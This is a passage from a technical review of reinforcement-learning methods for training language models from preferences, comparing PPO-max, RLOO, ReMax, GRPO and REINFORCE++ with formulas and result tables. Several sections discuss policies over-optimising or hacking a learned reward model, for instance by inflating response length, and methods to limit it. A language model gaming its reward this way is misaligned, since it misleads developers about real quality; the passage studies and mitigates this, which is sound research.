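Reward scaling divides each score by the standard deviation of past scores, $r/\sigma(r)$. Runs failed in the same way with and without it. That makes sense if the failures come from responses that the reward model overrates, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which responses score highest.

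Reward normalisation with clipping also subtracts the mean and then cuts off extreme values:

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma(r)},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right).$$

Normalising and clipping the reward made training steadier. Suppose past scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and $\delta=0.3$, one of the values tested. Responses that score 2.5 and 5 both get a reward of 0.3, so raising the score from 2.5 to 5 doesn't increase the reward. If the scores are normally distributed, about three quarters of responses are clipped to one of the two limits, and the reward is close to a simple label of above or below average.

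Even so, the run with $\delta=0.3$ was stable only for a time. The measurements used as warning signs kept rising, which Zheng and colleagues took to mean that longer training would end in the same collapse. Looser limits let the policy change more and reach higher rewards late in training, but higher rewards did not reliably mean better answers. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest combining a loose limit with another restraint on the policy.

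The same operation can apply to advantages instead of rewards, using the mean and standard deviation of each minibatch. Clipping advantages tightly stabilised training about as well as clipping rewards, but the right threshold was harder to find.

The paper advises against stacking these operations. They have similar effects, so a second one should add little, and changes to the advantages and to the value network's loss interfered with each other. Two combinations did converge: reward scaling with a clipped value loss, and normalising and clipping both rewards and advantages. The second stacks these operations, so the experiments support the advice less firmly than its wording implies.

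Rescaling the reward has another drawback in a program that also whitens advantages, because it then mainly changes the relative weight of the KL penalty. If the program halves the reward and then subtracts the KL penalty, the penalty counts twice as much relative to the score. Whitening the advantages later largely undoes the change in overall scale but leaves this ratio unchanged.

Later practice has varied. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes an open-source training framework, lists both reward normalisation and advantage normalisation among its stabilising tricks. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, normalised rewards with a running mean and standard deviation, as in PPO-max, and found that training often diverged suddenly. Normalising advantages within each batch worked much better for them.

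Whitening also caused a new problem late in training. Suppose the advantages in a batch have a standard deviation of 2 at first, when responses differ clearly in quality, and 0.1 later, when mostly noise is left. Whitening rescales both to 1, so the updates stay large after the useful signal has gone. Once the reward stopped rising, Kutalev and Markoff saw the gradient become chaotic while whitening kept its length steady, which slowly degraded the model. Their remedy was to stop early or lower the learning rate.

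### Keeping the policy near its starting point

Every rescaling method could make training converge for a while, but only two constraints on the policy kept it stable for long. The more practical one was a per-token KL penalty. With a weight of 0.05, it visibly corrected the later part of the run, where the other methods had begun to drift. Earlier work at Anthropic had used a weight of 0.001 and found little effect, possibly because the penalty was 50 times weaker. When Zheng and colleagues varied the weight, weaker penalties gave higher rewards and more drift.

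Clipping the reward makes the KL penalty more effective. In the failed summarisation runs, the reward model's score had outweighed the penalty. If normalised rewards are clipped to between −0.3 and 0.3, a policy can gain at most 0.6, and at a penalty weight of 0.05, a KL divergence of 12 cancels that gain. This may be why a loose clip and a KL penalty work well together, though the paper reports no test of this explanation.

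The other lasting restraint was an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. It adds a multiple of

$$H(\pi_\theta) = -\sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)$$

to the objective, where $a$ runs over the possible next tokens. An optimiser can keep raising this quantity by making the text more random, so the bonus needs a cap. Changing the cap by only 10% made training fail, and even a well-tuned bonus had no obvious advantage over the KL penalty.

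Zheng and colleagues also tried fixing the old policy in PPO's probability ratio at the reference model, as if PPO kept all its old responses. This did less harm than they expected, causing fluctuations only late in training. Combining it with a KL penalty made training even steadier but the final model worse.

### Preparing the value network

The summarisation work did not establish how much a value network gains from starting as a copy of the reward model. In the PPO-max experiments, it gained very little. A value network that started from the supervised model, with a new random output layer, converged to similar results, and the choice affected only the first part of training.

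Training the value network before the policy made more difference. Zheng and colleagues held the policy fixed until the value network's loss was close to zero, which made the start of the run steadier. Otherwise, early updates rely on poor advantage estimates and pull the policy in inconsistent directions. Zheng and colleagues recommend this instead of the usual warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from zero.

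A later experiment on reasoning tasks also found that the benefit comes early. *S3AC* (2026) reports that a 35-billion-parameter model's value network was more accurate at the start of reinforcement learning when it had been prepared on responses from several policies. The gap between the two networks compared narrowed as both adapted to the current policy. They had also been prepared on different amounts of data.

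Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, took the idea further by training a value model once on preference data, freezing it, and using its predictions as the advantages throughout PPO. The resulting models matched or beat those of other methods on chat benchmarks, and training took 30–45% less time. But the frozen model's errors cannot be corrected during the run, and they bias the gradient. The frozen model also replaces the reward model during policy training, so the result does not isolate the effect of pretraining the value network.

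The PPO-max experiments also varied $\lambda$. As expected, the advantage estimates had the smallest variance at $\lambda=0$, but training was numerically less stable there. The other runs used $\lambda=0.9$.

### Two kinds of clipping that made little difference

Changing the threshold for ratio clipping, PPO's best-known safeguard, had almost no effect, and ratio clipping did not keep training stable the way the KL penalty did. Runs with different gradient-norm clipping thresholds were also hard to tell apart, but PPO-max still clips the gradient norm, as most PPO implementations do by default.

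One reason may be that a threshold can be so low that it shortens almost every gradient. Optimisers such as Adam then largely compensate, so the choice of threshold hardly matters. In *S3AC*, raising the threshold from 1 to 10 while preparing the value network cut the share of clipped updates from 99.7% to 12.5% but left the final value loss about the same. That experiment concerns the value network on reasoning tasks, so it shows that training can be insensitive to the threshold but does not directly explain the PPO-max result.

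### The final recipe and the human evaluation

PPO-max normalises and clips rewards using their past mean and variance, then subtracts a KL penalty. It starts the value network as a copy of the reward model, trains it before the policy starts to change, and clips its loss. It also clips gradient norms, keeps only a small store of past responses, and mixes in some ordinary language-model training to protect general abilities. In tests on Chinese exam questions, PPO lowered scores, and this extra training made the drop smaller.

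Training with this recipe stayed stable for 10,000 steps. Human annotators then compared the English model with the supervised model it had started from. On harmlessness prompts, they preferred the PPO-max response in 62% of comparisons and the supervised one in 5%. The gap was smaller on helpfulness, at 44% to 30%. GPT-4's judgments were broadly similar. GPT-4 also judged the models against ChatGPT on harmlessness, and the share of comparisons that the English model lost fell from 45% to 24%.

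These figures compare the whole recipe with no reinforcement learning, so they do not show how much each practice contributed. They also omit the most useful comparison, with plain PPO stopped before it collapses. Zheng and colleagues argue that the best policy in a failing run should appear before the collapse. PPO-max may have improved the best available model, or only made a good one easier to find. The ablations cannot settle this because most of them used Chinese data and were aimed at stability, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a stable run does not guarantee a better model.

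### Larger effects on code than on preferences

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared PPO with direct preference optimisation, which learns from human comparisons without a separate reward model. To get the best from PPO, they added advantage normalisation, then a larger batch, then a reference model that slowly follows the policy as a moving average, and measured the model's quality after each addition.

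They tested these on a dialogue dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and on two sets of programming problems with verifiable rewards, APPS and CodeContest. A second reward model, not used in training, scored the dialogue responses. The programming columns show the share of problems solved within 5 attempts for the easiest level of APPS and within 1,000 attempts for CodeContest.

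| Model | Dialogue score (preference reward) | APPS, introductory (verifiable) | CodeContest (verifiable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

On code, whether PPO helped or did harm depended on the additions. On dialogue, basic PPO achieved about 94% of the total gain, and the larger batch did not raise the score. The type of reward may explain this difference, but so could model size, since the dialogue model had 7 billion parameters and the coding model 34 billion. Still, anyone who relied on the coding results for preference training would expect far too much from a larger batch.

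The moving reference model fits poorly with the PPO-max findings, since it loosens the restraint that made long runs possible. Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed reference can hold the policy back on hard tasks. Moving the reference is less risky with code, where test cases check the result, than with a reward model whose scores become less reliable as the policy drifts. On the preference task, moving the reference brought a gain of only 0.002.

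### Why reward scaling helped simulated robots

Some of the practices in the PPO-max study came from reinforcement learning in simulated environments, where reward scaling had a much better record. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to walk with every combination of four practices: reward scaling, value-loss clipping, a special network initialisation and a falling learning rate. They tuned the learning rate for each of the 16 combinations and used five random seeds. The highest rewards required all the practices except value-loss clipping.

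They scaled rewards slightly differently, dividing by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum,

$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad r_t' = \frac{r_t}{\sigma(R)},$$

where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that reduces the influence of older rewards. A robot gets a reward at every step, and the total can grow enormously as it learns to walk. Keeping the totals in a narrow range plausibly makes them easier for the value network to predict. A chat model usually gets one score per response and starts from a policy that already writes well, so scaling has less to correct.

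The two studies also measured success differently. In the robot tasks, the reward is the goal, so a method that reaches a higher reward has done better. In preference training, the reward is a learned proxy for human judgement, and helping the policy raise it faster may cause over-optimisation sooner. Reward scaling could therefore work as intended and still not help.

The two studies agree on ratio clipping. Engstrom and colleagues removed it and searched for the best combination of the other practices. Average reward fell from 3,292 to 2,867 on a walking task and from 2,513 to 2,371 on a hopping task, but rose slightly, from 806 to 831, on a humanoid task. PPO with clipping but without the extra practices did worse than the unclipped version on all three tasks. Clipping also did not keep probability ratios within its limits.

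### Bounded rewards in later preference experiments

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, the most direct recent follow-up, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared ways of transforming a learned preference reward. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and used another language model to compare its responses with those of the supervised model. The table gives the PPO model's length-corrected win rate after one pass through the data, so 50% means no improvement. Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a response from the reference model.

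| Transformation | Reward used in training | Win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $r$ | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Normalisation | $(r-\mu)/s$ | 0.0% | 3,183 |
| Clipping | $\mathrm{clip}(r,\,\mu-s,\,\mu+s)$ | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Min–max scaling | $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Preference as Reward | $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Normalisation and clipping, the two operations that PPO-max applies to rewards, each failed completely when used alone. Clipping probably failed because its limits move. As the average score rises, $\mu$ and the upper limit rise with it, so the policy can always get more reward by raising the average further. PPO-max subtracts the mean before clipping, so this experiment does not test it. The KL penalty also had a weight of only 0.005, a tenth of the value in the PPO-max tests. In a separate comparison, Fu and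 colleagues raised the weight from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowered the reward but increased the win rate. Capping the reward had a similar effect.

Preference as Reward replaces the raw score with the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the response to one from the reference model. When the two responses have equal scores, raising the policy's score by one point increases the training reward from 0.50 to 0.73. When the policy's response is already 4 points ahead, another point adds only 0.01. The policy therefore learns quickly at first but gains little reward from reaching extreme scores, where the reward model is least reliable. In a second pass through the data, the win rate fell with min–max scaling but stayed roughly steady with this method.

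Fu and colleagues credit part of the improvement to lower variance, and prove that the variance of the discounted total reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. At their setting of $\gamma=0.999$, that bound is one million, which is too loose to explain the improvement. A simpler and better argument is that, leaving the KL penalty aside, a single reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, whereas an unbounded score has no such limit. The value network's loss was smaller and steadier with the bounded reward. The method also made less difference under GRPO, which has no value network, so much of the benefit may come through that network.

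The advantage also depended on the base model. Without any transformation, 9-billion-parameter Gemma and 8-billion-parameter Llama models collapsed during PPO, while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved steadily with or without one. To check the automatic judge, two of the researchers rated 200 comparisons from the smaller Gemma model's training. One preferred the trained policy in 70% of comparisons and the other in 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.

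Where plain PPO collapsed, bounding the reward mostly kept the policy good for longer. It had only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint, so an engineer who tests checkpoints often and stops training at the right time loses little by leaving the reward unbounded.

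## Dropping the value network: the REINFORCE and leave-one-out experiments

Much of the work in the PPO experiments went into deciding how to initialise the value network, when to train it, and how to limit the damage from its errors. The network also takes a lot of memory and compute. PPO usually keeps four models in memory (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network) and trains two of them. In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues at the AI company Cohere argued that preference training can do without the value network, because the noise it was meant to remove is a minor problem when the policy starts as a capable language model.

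### Why noise might matter less after pretraining

Earlier attempts to train text generators with REINFORCE often failed, and researchers blamed high variance. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that those policies started from random or weak parameters, whereas a fine-tuned model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. In their Llama model, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the most probable token had about 60% of the probability once the response had begun, and the top 16 had more than 90%. They conclude that very large, erratic gradients are unlikely, so reducing variance further is not worth the added bias.

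Concentration reduces the noise, but by less than these percentages might suggest. If token $a$ has probability $p_a$, the average squared length of the log-probability gradient, measured at the model's output scores, is $1-\sum_a p_a^2$. This averages between 0.40 and 0.64 when the average top probability is 60%, compared with almost 1 for a uniform choice among 32,000 tokens. Pretraining therefore removes roughly half of this part of the noise, which is useful, but the rest is not negligible. The stronger evidence is that training works despite the noise.

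Their direct evidence is the test described earlier, in which PPO's reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. But lowering $\lambda$ is only one way of reducing variance, and it introduces bias. An inaccurate value network would produce the same pattern, and even the run at $\lambda=1$ kept a learned baseline.

### The whole response as one action

PPO treats each token as a separate action and each unfinished response as a new state to evaluate. This suits a robot, whose surroundings may respond unpredictably to each movement. When a language model picks a token, the only effect is to add that token to the text, and the reward model scores only the finished response. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore treat the whole response as a single action taken in reply to the prompt, so they don't need a value network to evaluate partial responses.

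REINFORCE adjusts every token whether it treats each token or the whole response as an action, and the two versions differ only in the weight on each adjustment. In the token-by-token version with $\lambda=1$, a token's weight is the response's reward less the KL penalties from that token onwards, minus a baseline for the text so far. In the single-action version, all tokens share one weight, which is the penalised reward of the whole response minus one baseline. The average gradient is the same because a token cannot affect the penalties on earlier tokens. The single-action version is simpler but may have higher variance.

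The cheapest baseline is a moving average, the mean of all rewards seen so far in training:

$$b_{\text{MA}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} R(x_s,y_s).$$

A moving-average baseline removes the reward model's arbitrary offset with almost no extra computation, but it is the same for every prompt. Suppose responses to one prompt score between 7 and 9, responses to another score between 1 and 3, and the moving average is 5. Training then makes every response to the first prompt more likely, including the worst, and every response to the second less likely. Preference rewards are prone to this problem because people compare two responses to the same prompt, and their choices don't determine how scores for different prompts should compare.

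### The leave-one-out baseline

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Wouter Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019, builds a separate baseline for each prompt. The policy writes $k$ independent responses, and the baseline for each one is the mean reward of the others:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

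For four responses with rewards 2, 4, 6 and 8, the calculation is:

| Reward | Mean of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | −4 |
| 4 | 5.33 | −1.33 |
| 6 | 4.67 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |

The two better responses become more likely and the two worse ones less likely. Adding 100 to all four rewards would not change the advantages.

Leaving out a response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, and *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) notes that this independence makes the estimate unbiased. Subtracting the mean of all four rewards instead would give advantages of −3, −1, 1 and 3, three quarters of the RLOO values. The average gradient would point in the same direction but be a quarter smaller, so in practice a slightly higher learning rate would make up the difference.

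In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with rewards 11 and 10, RLOO with two samples gives an estimate of 0 when both samples are the same response and 0.5 when they differ. The average is 0.25, which is the true gradient, and the standard deviation is also 0.25. Without a baseline, the two-sample estimate has a standard deviation of 3.7. The remaining noise in RLOO comes from the baseline, which is the reward of only one other response.

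With two samples, RLOO also resembles methods that learn directly from preference pairs. It raises the log-probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one. Both changes are weighted by half the gap between the two rewards, so the update is small when the rewards are close.

### The Cohere experiments

Ahmadian and colleagues compared these methods on the TL;DR summarisation data that OpenAI had used and on HH, Anthropic's collection of human preferences between helpful and harmless chat responses. They used a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on both datasets and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on HH. For each run, they took the checkpoint with the highest reward on test prompts. GPT-4 then compared that checkpoint's responses with the reference summaries in TL;DR or the responses people had preferred in HH.

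In the table, plain policy gradient means PPO with $\lambda=1$ and no clipping or probability ratios. RAFT is a simpler method that generates $k$ responses and fine-tunes the policy on the best one. The last column gives the average response length on HH with Llama.

| Method | TL;DR win rate (%) | HH, Pythia (%) | HH, Llama (%) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
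| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Plain policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

Simplifying PPO to plain policy gradient raised the win rate by 2.8 points on TL;DR, 7.2 on HH with Pythia and 20.3 on HH with Llama. Treating the response as one action, with a moving-average baseline, added only another 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. Switching from that to RLOO with four samples added a further 7.2, 5.8 and 8.8 points.

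That last step reduces variance. RLOO has a better baseline than REINFORCE and averages over more responses, and both make the gradient less noisy without adding bias. The study is therefore much clearer evidence for avoiding bias than for ignoring variance. However, two samples did better than four on HH with Pythia, even though four should give a less noisy gradient.

Ratio clipping had almost no effect in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. It affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and PPO did no worse when they switched it off for both the policy and the value network. Removing the probability ratio as well gave, if anything, a slightly higher reward. They took only two gradient steps on each batch, so the policy had little time to move away from the one that generated the responses. The result fits the PPO-max finding that the clipping threshold hardly mattered, but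 it does not apply to training on older responses.

Ahmadian and colleagues also added random noise to the reward model's scores, with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5. Training reward fell for both RLOO and RAFT, but it fell far more for RAFT at the two higher noise levels. RAFT trains only on the top-ranked response, so when noise puts the wrong response first, the policy learns to imitate that response. RLOO trains on every response, and noise that is drawn afresh each time with a mean of zero cancels out over many updates.

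The noise test did not include PPO, so it gives no reason to prefer RLOO to a value network. It also did not cover consistent errors in the reward model, which a policy trained with RLOO would learn.

### How far to trust the gap with PPO

A PPO model whose chat responses average 16.5 tokens has probably gone wrong in training. In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO on the same HH data, and its responses averaged 132 tokens. The two projects used different software, reward models and versions of Llama, so the lengths need not match. But the difference is large enough to show that PPO does not necessarily produce very short responses on this dataset.

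The TL;DR figures raise a similar doubt. PPO's win rate was 67.6% in the Cohere study but nearly 80% in the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, who used a Pythia model of the same size. The two studies used different judges, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 respectively, which accounts for an unknown part of the gap.

Unequal tuning of the learning rate is a weaker explanation. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and two for PPO, but both searches included the lowest rate, which all the methods ended up using. PPO's other settings, including those of the value network, seem more likely to have caused the trouble.

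GPT-4, the judge, may have widened RLOO's lead over PPO on HH by favouring longer responses. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that PPO with response length as its only reward reproduced most of the gains that PPO with a learned reward model achieved in automated preference tests. On HH, GPT-4 was asked which response was more helpful, with no mention of brevity, and RLOO led PPO by 32 points. On TL;DR, where GPT-4 was asked to look for a precise and concise summary, the lead was 10 points. Length does not explain all of RLOO's results, since it also beat DPO on HH with much shorter responses. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check GPT-4's judgements against human ones or study over-optimisation.

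RLOO also had more data to learn from, because it used two or four responses per prompt while PPO used one. The comparison between PPO and REINFORCE avoids this problem, but its largest gap is on HH with Llama, where PPO's short responses make the result least reliable.

Later results support the more modest conclusion that RLOO performs about as well as PPO and needs less memory and time. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) introduced an RLOO trainer for the company's open-source library and compared the two methods. GPT-4 rated their responses similarly. RLOO used 50–70% less GPU memory, and trained twice as fast with 1-billion-parameter models and up to three times as fast with 6.9-billion-parameter models.

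RLOO can also over-optimise a reward model. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), RLOO was used for preference training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and its reward rose quickly and then levelled off while responses grew longer. Its raw win rate was close to that of a method with more conservative updates, but its length-corrected win rate was 3–4 points lower. Both methods used the leave-one-out baseline, so the difference came from how each method updated the policy in response to the advantages.

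### ReMax: the greedy response as a baseline

ReMax gets a baseline for each prompt from one additional response. The policy samples a response $y$ as usual, then writes a second response $\bar y$ by always choosing the most probable token. The gradient estimate is

$$\hat g = \big[r(x,y)-r(x,\bar y)\big]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

For a given policy and prompt, the greedy response $\bar y$ is fixed, so its score does not depend on the sampled response and using it as a baseline adds no bias. In the two-response example, the baseline would be 10 or 11. Either value cuts the standard deviation of a single estimate from 5.25 to 0.25.

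How much the greedy baseline helps in general is less certain, because the most probable response's score can be far from the average. Li and colleagues prove that the baseline lowers variance for one-token responses with two options, as long as the better option has probability at most 0.5. The proof also requires positive rewards. If two almost equally likely options score 1 and −1, the gradient estimate has almost no variance without a baseline, and subtracting the greedy score adds some.

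ReMax takes little compute because it generates and scores the greedy response but never trains on it. On four GPUs with the same memory-saving settings, one PPO iteration took 5.1 seconds to generate text and 52.9 seconds to compute gradients for its two networks. ReMax took 10.6 seconds for generation and 25.8 seconds for gradients. A full pass through the data took 2.8 hours with ReMax and 6.0 hours with PPO. The conference version of *ReMax* (2024) reports a memory saving of about 46% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

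ReMax also uses less compute per prompt than RLOO, which trains on every response it generates. But RLOO learns more from the same amount of generated text, so Ahmadian and colleagues preferred it.

With Llama 2 on the HH data, ReMax and PPO reached the same average reward, 5.13. On a separate set of 805 questions, GPT-4 preferred ReMax's responses in 63.6% of comparisons. ReMax's responses on the HH test prompts were longer (178 tokens versus PPO's 132), so length may explain some of that preference. The equal rewards support the claim that PPO's value network was unnecessary here more than the claim that ReMax produces better responses.

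The same project provides the clearest evidence that variance matters. When Li and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B on the HH data with plain REINFORCE, the gradients became very large and the reward failed to improve. ReMax trained the same model successfully. Both runs began with a pretrained model, so pretraining alone did not make the variance harmless.

This result is compatible with the Cohere experiments, because Li and colleagues used REINFORCE with no baseline, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues subtracted at least a moving average. The claim that variance is a minor problem in preference training is plausible only once a baseline has removed the reward model's arbitrary offset. Model size may also matter, since Li and colleagues did not try plain REINFORCE on a larger model.

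### Replies from later work

Most developers of reasoning models have since followed Cohere's advice to drop the value network. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), training with verifiable rewards now largely uses baselines computed from several responses to the same prompt. This trend shows that the approach is practical, but not that low variance is unimportant, since the extra responses are used to reduce variance.

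*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) challenges the trend, reporting that methods with a value network needed fewer samples than methods without one. The average reward of eight responses predicted the value at intermediate points poorly because it is the same before and after a mistake, whereas a value network's estimate can in principle change. This difference should matter most in long responses where a single step decides the outcome, and least in the short summaries and chat replies of the Cohere study.

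In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (October 2026), Huang, Yan and colleagues reply more directly to the claim about variance. They accept that a pretrained model can train stably without aggressive variance reduction, but argue that reducing variance still improves the result because zero-mean noise in each update can do lasting damage over many updates.

Noisy updates do damage by reducing the variety of the policy's responses. Suppose two equally good responses each have a probability of 0.5, and a noisy update shifts 0.1 of probability from one to the other, with equal chance in either direction. Averaged over the two possible shifts, each response still has a probability of 0.5. But either shift lowers the policy's entropy from 0.69 to 0.67, because an even split has the highest entropy. The next batch comes from the shifted policy, so nothing restores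 the even split, and the losses accumulate. The proof assumes that entropy curves downwards along every possible update, as it does in this example.

Huang, Yan and colleagues tested for the effect by giving every response a reward of 1, so that the policy had nothing to learn and only sampling noise could change it systematically. Entropy still fell over the run. It also fell in the long term when every response got a reward of −1, which might be expected to increase variety because it penalises the most probable responses most often.

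Their evidence from ordinary reinforcement learning is more limited. Models trained on verifiable rewards with and without advantage estimation reached similar rewards on the training problems, but entropy fell further in the models trained without it. One of these tests used a 360-million-parameter model, school maths problems and a single random seed. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that advantage estimation preserves variety than that it improves accuracy, and it doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to matter with a learned preference reward and a KL penalty.

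The Cohere results show no sign of such a benefit. On HH with Llama, a measure of word-pair diversity was 0.50 for REINFORCE and 0.43 for RLOO with four samples, although RLOO should have had the less noisy gradient. This is weak evidence against the theory, because RLOO's responses were also longer, and longer texts tend to repeat more word pairs.

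## Normalising within a prompt or across the batch: GRPO and REINFORCE++

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on maths problems, has become a default choice for training without a value network. Like RLOO, it compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt, but it also divides by their spread. For $k$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$, the advantage of response $i$ is

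$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s+\epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in the response gets the same advantage, which then enters a PPO-style objective with ratio clipping.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes updates independent of the reward model's scale, so doubling every score doesn't change them. But it discards the absolute size of the differences between responses. Rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a standard deviation of 2.24 and give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03 have a standard deviation of 0.011 and give the same four advantages. A difference of 0.03 is probably well within the reward model's error, so the order of the second group may be close to random, yet GRPO gives it the same weight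 as the first.

Alternatively, one can subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation across the whole batch. The table shows the result for a batch made up of these two groups.

| Divide by | Advantages for 5.00, 5.01, 5.02, 5.03 | Advantages for 2, 4, 6, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 | −3, −1, 1, 3 |
| Group's spread (GRPO) | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
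| Batch's spread | −0.009, −0.003, 0.003, 0.009 | −1.90, −0.63, 0.63, 1.90 |

With the batch's spread, the near-tie has almost no influence on the update.

### What researchers mean by bias

Researchers mean different things when they call GRPO's advantage biased, and some of these matter much more than others. The simplest complaint is that GRPO includes each response's own reward in the mean it subtracts from that reward. As in the four-response RLOO example, this only multiplies every advantage by $(k-1)/k$. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that without the division by the standard deviation, the average gradients of GRPO and RLOO differ only by this factor.

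RLOO's gradient estimate becomes biased if a response's reward depends on the rest of its group, as it does when developers add a bonus for diversity. With two responses, both get the same bonus for differing from each other, so subtracting the mean cancels it. Gao and colleagues tested this on survey questions, where the aim was to match the distribution of human opinions. GRPO with two responses per question collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 after. An estimator that credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward cut the error to 0.08.

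Dividing by the group's standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the policy succeeds with probability $p$. In a large group, the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO multiplies the gradient by about 2 for a prompt with $p=0.5$ and by about 3.3 for one with $p=0.9$. In effect, it maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the average success rate, which gives more weight to very easy and very hard prompts. With preference rewards, the extra weight goes to prompts where all the policy's responses score about the same.

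In a small group, the spread also depends on the very response whose advantage it scales. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, analyse this for normally distributed rewards. If a response's reward lies a distance $e$ from the prompt's true mean, and $\sigma^2$ is the true variance, the expected squared spread of the group is

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2\mid e] = \frac{(k-1)^2}{k^2}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{k-1}{k^2}\,e^2.$$

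An extreme reward increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, which compresses that reward's advantage. This distorts the gradient by reducing the difference in weight between a good response and an excellent one. Hu and colleagues conclude that the advantage is biased because its average does not equal $e$. That definition of bias is too strict, because dividing by the exact $\sigma$ would also count as biased, even though it only rescales the prompt's gradient.

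This distortion does not occur with right-or-wrong rewards, because all correct responses to a prompt share the same expected advantage $a$, and all incorrect ones share the same expected advantage $b$. The average gradient is then $(a-b)\nabla_\theta p$, which points towards a higher success rate $p$.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, use yet another definition of bias. They mainly study right-or-wrong rewards without dividing by the group's spread, and compare GRPO's advantage $r_i-\bar r$ with the ideal $r_i-p$. They count only groups with both correct and incorrect responses, because the others have zero advantages and produce no update. In these mixed groups, the advantage is too low on average when $p$ is below 0.5 and too high when $p$ is above 0.5. Dividing by the spread does not remove this bias.

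This finding is compatible with the proof that the average gradient is only rescaled. Take a hard prompt with $p=0.1$ and eight responses. About 43% of groups contain no correct response. The remaining groups have an average success rate of 0.176 instead of 0.1, so their advantages are too low by 0.076 on average. An incorrect response in one of these groups gets −0.168 on average, although its ideal advantage is −0.1. But an incorrect response gets zero when the whole group fails, so its average over all groups is −0.0875, seven eighths of the ideal value. A correct response averages 0.7875, also seven eighths of its ideal 0.9. Once the groups with no update are counted, only the factor $(k-1)/k$ remains, and Yang and colleagues themselves note that the average error over all groups is zero.

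They also propose a correction that tracks the policy's success rate over time and gives more weight to hard prompts. It improved results on five maths benchmarks. This is evidence that emphasising hard problems helps, but not necessarily that the original gradient was wrong.

This form of bias should almost vanish in preference training, because a reward model rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score, so nearly every group produces an update. It can return if the training program discards groups with similar scores. Yang and colleagues prove that such a filter biases the advantages whenever it changes the expected group mean.

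### The preference test of REINFORCE++

Hu and colleagues propose normalising over the whole batch, and their basic method, REINFORCE++, needs only one response per prompt. For each token, it subtracts the KL penalties for that token and all later ones from the reward-model score, then normalises the results across the batch. A second version, for reasoning tasks, first subtracts the mean reward of several responses to the same prompt.

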